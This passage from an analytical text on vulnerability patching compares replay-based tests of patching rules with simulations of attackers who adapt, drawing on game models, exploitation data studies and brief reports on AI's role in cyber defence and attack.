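In Dueling Knapsack, patches work perfectly and do no harm beyond using up the defender's budget. *The Critical Node Game* (Dragotto, Boukhtouta and colleagues, 2023) drops both assumptions in a game about cloud networks. The defender chooses which nodes to protect and the attacker chooses which to attack, each within a budget. Node $i$ is worth $p_i^d$ to the defender and $p_i^a$ to the attacker, and it contributes to the payoffs as follows.

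| | Defender gets | Attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no protection | $p_i^d$ | $-\gamma p_i^a$ |
| Attack, no protection | $\delta p_i^d$ | $p_i^a$ |
| Attack and protection | $\eta p_i^d$ | $(1-\eta)p_i^a$ |
| Protection, no attack | $\epsilon p_i^d$ | $0$ |

The parameters lie between 0 and 1, with $\delta<\eta<\epsilon$. Protection therefore reduces the damage from an attack but does not eliminate it. If $\epsilon$ is below 1, protection also slows the node down when nobody attacks, as strict firewall rules might. The attacker incurs a penalty of $\gamma p_i^a$ for not attacking an unprotected node.

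In half of the tests, $\delta=0.48$, $\eta=0.6$ and $\epsilon=0.75$. Protecting a node then saves 12% of its value if it is attacked and wastes 25% if it isn't, so protection is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 68%. On a real network of 656 resources run by the telecoms company Ericsson, with these parameters and $\gamma=0$, raising the defence budget from 30% to 75% of the cost of protecting everything made practically no difference to the defender's payoff when the attacker's budget covered 3% or 10% of the network. The high threshold for worthwhile protection probably explains this result.

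Dragotto and colleagues measure the outcome with a "price of security", the defender's best payoff in any outcome divided by its payoff in its best equilibrium. In their five-node example these payoffs are 52 and 29.2, so the price is 1.78. (The attack budget printed for that example, 25.5, can't be right, because an attacker with that much budget would gain by hitting more nodes. A budget of 8 fits the equilibria they report.) They take a price near 1 as a sign of efficient defence, but a weak attack can also produce one. On the Ericsson network, with the parameters above and a defence budget of 75%, the average price rose from 1.07 to 1.24 as the attack budget rose from 3% to 30%.

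Dragotto and colleagues' algorithm looks for a pure equilibrium and, if it finds none, returns an approximate one in which neither side can gain more than a slack $\Phi$ by switching. On artificial networks with 300 nodes, the slack averaged 175. They point out that this is only 2% of the defender's payoff, but it is 36% of the attacker's, which averaged 480. With that much to gain, an attacker may well not behave as the equilibrium predicts. In the running example of Dueling Knapsack, the smallest possible slack for a pair of definite plans is 5, almost as much as the value of the game.

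Mixed plans avoid this problem. If every node's value to the attacker is the same multiple of its value to the defender, the Critical Node Game is also equivalent to a zero-sum game, and a linear program can find a mixed equilibrium. The game still doesn't handle shared machines, though, because its payoffs add up node by node and the links between nodes matter only through the values the planner assigns.

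## Testing a patching rule against an attacker who responds

Analysts usually compare patching rules by replaying them on records of past exploitation. They apply each rule using only the information available on each date, and count how much exploitation it would have stopped. Replay uses real attacks, but it assumes that attackers would have exploited the same vulnerabilities whatever the defender patched.

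In the running example, suppose the defender has always patched B and C, so every recorded attack is on A. In a replay of these attacks, always patching A loses nothing, while the current rule loses 10. But an attacker who learns of the change will exploit B and C, and the new rule will then lose 11, which is more than the current rule loses.

Recorded exploitation dates can also be years too late. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) collected exploitation dates for 3,756 vulnerabilities. For 2,401 of them, the date was only the day a catalogue listed the vulnerability. Of all the dates, 1,041 fell on days when a catalogue listed or imported a whole batch, often years after exploitation began. In a replay that uses such dates, a rule can appear to stop attacks that had already happened.

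### A simulated attacker who responds

Jiang and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much the attacker's response matters. Each instance runs for eight periods and has eight vulnerabilities, which appear during the first four periods, each on 20 to 100 machines. A published score ranks the vulnerabilities by the damage they do per machine, but it orders two unequal vulnerabilities correctly only 70% of the time. If a vulnerability has a remedy, as 80% do, a public catalogue lists it two periods after exploitation begins.

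Besides some routine repairs, defenders can repair 5% of the original number of affected machines per period. The main comparison is between two ways of spending that budget:

- **Evidence-first** repairs listed vulnerabilities, then spends anything left over in order of score.
- **Score-first** ignores the catalogue and works down the list in order of score.

The status quo reserves 80% of the budget for listed vulnerabilities and spends the rest by score.

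The attacker sees the rule and chooses which exploits to develop, paying a one-off cost for each. A plan is a set of exploits to develop, so eight vulnerabilities give 256 possible plans. The attacker chooses a plan with net payoff $u$ with probability proportional to $e^{4u/v}$, where $v$ is a fixed scale for the instance. More profitable plans are therefore more likely, but the attacker doesn't always choose the best one. The test with a responding attacker recalculates these probabilities for each rule, whereas replay keeps the ones calculated for the status quo.

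Jiang and colleagues fixed three development costs in advance and ran the comparison on 1,600 new instances. One loss point is the damage from one unpatched machine of weight 1 during one period of exploitation.

| Development cost | Better rule in replay | Better rule when the attacker responds |
|---|---|---|
| Low | score-first, by 36.7 points | score-first, by 82.8 |
| Intermediate | evidence-first, by 23.3 | score-first, by 36.0 |
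| High | evidence-first, by 47.2 | evidence-first, by 82.1 |

At the intermediate cost, replay favours evidence-first by 3.0% of the status-quo loss, and the responding attacker makes score-first better by 4.7%.

The main reason is that the attacker develops fewer exploits under score-first, an average of 3.19 compared with 3.68 under evidence-first. Score-first starts on the highest-scoring vulnerabilities as soon as they appear, so some exploits are no longer worth developing. Having fewer exploits lowers score-first's loss by 88.4 points from the replay figure, but the remaining exploits are more damaging and add back 46.4. Evidence-first's loss is 17.2 points higher than in replay.

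The two tests disagreed at only 3 of the 21 costs tried, and at the intermediate cost they agreed once the attacker was limited to finishing one exploit per period. But the disagreement was larger in a test with only 32 vulnerabilities, where the gaps at a slightly higher cost were 6.0% and 8.6% in opposite directions.

### What the attacker believes

Suppose every defender has switched to a new rule, but the attacker believes that only a share $a$ of them has. The attacker then values an exploit plan $S$ at

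$$u_a(S)=(1-a)\,\ell_0(S)+a\,\ell_1(S)-C(S),$$

where $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ are the losses that the plan causes under the old and new rules, and $C$ is its development cost. At $a=0$ the attacker behaves as if nothing had changed, which is what replay assumes. At $a=1$ it responds fully. At the intermediate cost, the better rule changes from evidence-first to score-first when the attacker believes that about 43% of defenders have switched (95% interval 32% to 54%).

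Jiang and colleagues prove that, as $a$ rises, the expected loss under the new rule changes at a rate proportional to the covariance of $\ell_1$ and $\ell_1-\ell_0$ over the attacker's possible plans. The loss grows if the plans that do the most damage under the new rule tend to be those it handles worse than the old one. The loss changes smoothly, so if two rules rank in one order under replay and in the opposite order against the responding attacker, the order must switch at some value of $a$ in between.

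The attacker's response also depends on how many defenders adopt a rule. An organization that changes its rule alone hardly affects which exploits attackers develop, so it can use replay to rank its own losses. If thousands of organizations adopt a rule, they can change which exploits attackers develop and so affect organizations that keep the old rule.

Even then, relying on replay may do little harm. In another test, Jiang and colleagues used each method to choose how to split the budget between listed vulnerabilities and the score ranking, with 30% of defenders adopting the result. Allowing for the attacker's response reduced the loss by only 0.72% of the status-quo figure.

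### Two vulnerabilities worked through

A smaller example from Jiang and colleagues shows the reversal more simply. The scores are exact, and the attacker always picks its most profitable plan. Vulnerability U does 2 points of damage per machine on 40 machines, and the catalogue never lists it because it has no remedy. The model still lets defenders repair U, perhaps by a workaround such as switching a feature off. Vulnerability L does 1 point of damage per machine on 100 machines and can be listed. The defender can repair 7 machines per period beyond the routine repairs.

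| Exploits developed | Loss under status quo | Loss under evidence-first | Loss under score-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 228.8 | 228.8 | 228.8 |
| L | 594.6 | 574.9 | 650.5 |
| U and L | 935.1 | 954.8 | 879.2 |

Each exploit costs the attacker the same amount. An attacker who already has L gains another 229 points from U under score-first, 341 under the status quo and 380 under evidence-first. As the cost rises, the attacker therefore gives up U soonest under score-first and latest under evidence-first.

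| Cost per exploit | Developed under status quo | Under evidence-first | Under score-first | Better rule in replay | Better rule with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 229 | U, L | U, L | U, L | score-first, by 75.6 | score-first, by 75.6 |
| 229–341 | U, L | U, L | L | score-first, by 75.6 | score-first, by 304.3 |
| 341–380 | L | U, L | L | evidence-first, by 75.6 | score-first, by 304.3 |
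| 380–575 | L | L | L | evidence-first, by 75.6 | evidence-first, by 75.6 |
| 575–595 | L | none | L | evidence-first, by 75.6 | evidence-first, by 650.5 |
| 595–651 | none | none | L | equal | evidence-first, by 650.5 |
| above 651 | none | none | none | equal | equal |

The reversal happens between 341 and 380. Attackers have so far exploited only L, and evidence-first protects L better. But once defenders adopt evidence-first, an exploit for U becomes worth its cost.

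Between 595 and 651, replay fails for a different reason. The status quo already deters every attack, so there is no past exploitation to replay and the two rules look equal. But switching to score-first would make L worth exploiting, and the defender would lose 650.5 points.

Replay's error has a limit if the attacker always picks its most profitable plan. Let $S_0$ be its plan under the old rule and $S_1$ its plan under the new one. The attacker could have kept $S_0$, so $S_1$ must earn at least as much under the new rule after costs. Rearranging gives

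$$\ell_1(S_1)-\ell_1(S_0)\;\ge\; C(S_1)-C(S_0).$$

The left side is the true loss minus the replay loss. The true loss can be lower than the replay loss by at most the amount the attacker saves on development. If development is free, the right side is zero, so replay can't overstate a rule's loss.

The same argument applies to Dueling Knapsack, where unspent attack budget is worthless, if the attacker knows the patch plan or the probabilities behind it. A patching rule will then do no better against an attacker who responds than in an accurate replay, and even a rule that does well in replay may do badly against that attacker, as always patching A did in the opening example.

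### Ranking by predicted exploitation

Jiang and colleagues also tested a rule that patches the vulnerabilities that a statistical predictor, trained under the status quo, rates most likely to be exploited. With a slightly higher development cost than before, the rule's estimated gain over score-first in replay was 2.6% of the status-quo loss, but when the attacker responded, the rule lost 11.9% more than score-first.

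The predictor also became less accurate. Its concordance is the share of pairs in which it correctly picks the vulnerability more likely to be exploited, so guessing would score 0.5. Concordance was 0.653 when the attacker responded to score-first, but 0.568 when the attacker responded to the predictor's own ranking.

Retraining on the latest behaviour didn't solve the problem. Over ten rounds, the rule alternated between losing 10% to 12% more than score-first and losing about the same amount. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a two-step cycle between defenders' rankings and the attacker's response, much like the second-guessing between A and {B,C}. Averaging over all earlier rounds, as fictitious play does, removed most of the swings. At the end, the rule still lost about 2% more than score-first, even though it still showed a gain in replay.

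Multiplying the predicted probability by the published score worked better, beating score-first by 1.1% even after the attacker responded, probably because it includes the damage as well as the chance of an attack. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a rule performs, since a rule based on the exact exploitation probabilities under the status quo lost even more concordance, 0.170, yet clearly beat score-first.

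The prearranged reversals occur at costs where the attacker develops a large share of the exploits, whereas real attackers use only a small part of the list. Jiang and colleagues ran a variant with two attribute shares taken from public records. At two high costs, where the attacker developed exploits for only 4% and 2% of vulnerabilities under the status quo, evidence-first beat score-first in both tests, but replay understated its advantage by a factor of five or six. The predictor also showed clear gains in replay that disappeared when the attacker responded. The 4% and 2% figures aren't directly comparable to real exploitation rates, and the development costs are still invented.

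### How real attackers choose

The simulation assumes that attackers weigh the cost of a new exploit against its return. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, tested this for mass attackers, who go after large numbers of ordinary machines. In their model, the attacker's current exploits work on a share $\theta$ of $N$ machines, and patching shrinks that group at rate $\lambda$. A new exploit at time $T$ raises the share to $\theta'$. Expected revenue at a later time $t$ is then

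$$rN\left[\theta e^{-\lambda t}+(\theta'-\theta)e^{-\lambda(t-T)}\right],$$

where $r$ is the revenue per machine. The new exploit pays only through machines that the old ones couldn't reach. A second exploit for the same software version reaches no new machines, so an attacker who has to pay for it shouldn't want it.

Allodi and colleagues looked at pairs of successive attacks in records from the security company Symantec, which were collected in 2013 and covered more than a million machines. Both attacks usually used the same vulnerability, and two different vulnerabilities in the same software version were generally the rarest combination. The pattern was unclear for server software. Internet Explorer 7 was an exception that fits the theory, since the second exploit was almost a copy of the first and cost almost nothing. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit.

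These patterns fit an attacker who avoids unnecessary effort, but a few skilled developers with too little time could produce them too. In the game's terms, it is hard to tell from the data whether effort reduces the attacker's payoff or a tight budget limits the attacks. Allodi and colleagues consider a shortage of developers less likely because many sellers compete in underground markets.

An earlier study on the same data platform, Allodi and Massacci's *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015), comes closer to showing that attackers react to defenders. It found that an exploit lasts about two years before another replaces it. The arrival of new exploits depended on how often the software was updated, not on the passage of time or knowledge of the vulnerability. This suggests that attackers invest in new exploits when updates make their old ones less effective. The study doesn't show how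 attackers react when defenders patch the same number of vulnerabilities in a different order.

Exploitation looks much faster in more recent figures. VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) counts 884 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. For 29% of them, it appeared on or before the day the vulnerability was published. But GreyNoise reports that 40% of the vulnerabilities exploited in 2024 dated from 2020 or earlier. Both can be true, because some attackers rush to use new flaws while others keep using old exploits that still work. VulnCheck also counts exploitation by any attacker, including those who choose a few targets, whereas Allodi and colleagues modelled mass attacks.

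The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give selected large firms early access to its Mythos Preview model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that these firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese firms without access. Attackers still exploited about 6.5 of the selected firms' vulnerabilities a month within three months of disclosure, with no detectable change relative to other large firms. Public exploit code increased roughly in proportion to disclosures. Mosk interprets this as what one would expect from attackers who have limited capacity and choose vulnerabilities by expected return. The counts are small, however, so they rule out only a large change in exploitation, such as a doubling.

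This episode also shows a problem with fixed predictions. EPSS, the public exploitation forecast, gave the added vulnerabilities scores about as high as earlier ones, so the predicted number of attacks rose with disclosures, but the observed number did not. Mosk cautions that early scores partly measure how dangerous a flaw looks.

The clearest shift in Mosk's data was among independent researchers who report flaws, often for a reward. Those who had worked only on the selected firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' software. Part of the drop may continue an earlier trend. Attackers may also switch targets when their usual ones become less rewarding, but this is a guess.

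Attackers have moved to a nearby flaw in individual cases. In 2025, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Microsoft patched its SharePoint software, and within days attackers were exploiting a similar flaw that was still unpatched. In a laboratory test reported in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), an AI attacker that could adapt to each repair won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. A repair can pass a small replay test, such as rerunning the original exploit, without stopping other attacks.

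None of this measures how attackers respond when many defenders adopt a new patching rule. CISA's new deadlines for federal agencies may provide a test once they take effect. A researcher would still have to separate changes in attacks from changes in detection.

### Judging a patch plan

A planner can check a proposed patch plan or mixed plan in three steps.

1. **Find its worst-case loss.** Solve the attacker's knapsack against the coverage probabilities. If the attacker can see the patches, solve it separately for each plan in the mix and average the losses.
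2. **Find its loss against a cost-conscious attacker.** Charge the attacker a price per unit of exploit cost, as in the previous section, and record what the defender loses to the most profitable exploit plan. The right price is uncertain, so try several.
3. **Change the inputs.** Keep the patching probabilities fixed, alter one value or cost at a time, and solve the attacker's knapsack again.

The third step should include cheaper exploits. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) describes an exploit's worth as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. When that cost falls, software with few users can become worth attacking, so old records may contain few attacks on such software.

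The values also need checking. In the simulated attacks of *VulnGym* (2026), patching the most important machines first gave the strongest protection. Patching by CVSS severity favoured the outer layer of the network, so it gave less protection against attackers who got inside by phishing.

The table applies the three steps to the running example, with the defender's draw hidden. The replay row assumes that past attackers exploited only B and C.

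| Test | Always patch {B,C} | Patch {A} with probability 10/21, else {B,C} | Patch {A} half the time, else {B,C} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0 | 5.24 | 5.5 |
| Worst case | 10 | 5.24 | 5.5 |
| Attacker values an unspent unit at 1 | 10 | 5.24 | 5 |
| Worst case, A worth 12 | 12 | 6.29 | 6 |
| Worst case, B worth 8 | 10 | 6.19 | 6.5 |
| Worst case, all exploits 20% cheaper | 10 | 8.10 | 8 |

Always patching B and C looks perfect in replay but does worst in every other test. The even mix does slightly better than the other mix if the planner has undervalued A, and slightly worse if the planner has undervalued B. Cheaper exploits hurt both mixes more than either valuation error does, because the attacker can then afford A and B together. A planner who expects costs to fall that far should solve the game again using the lower costs.
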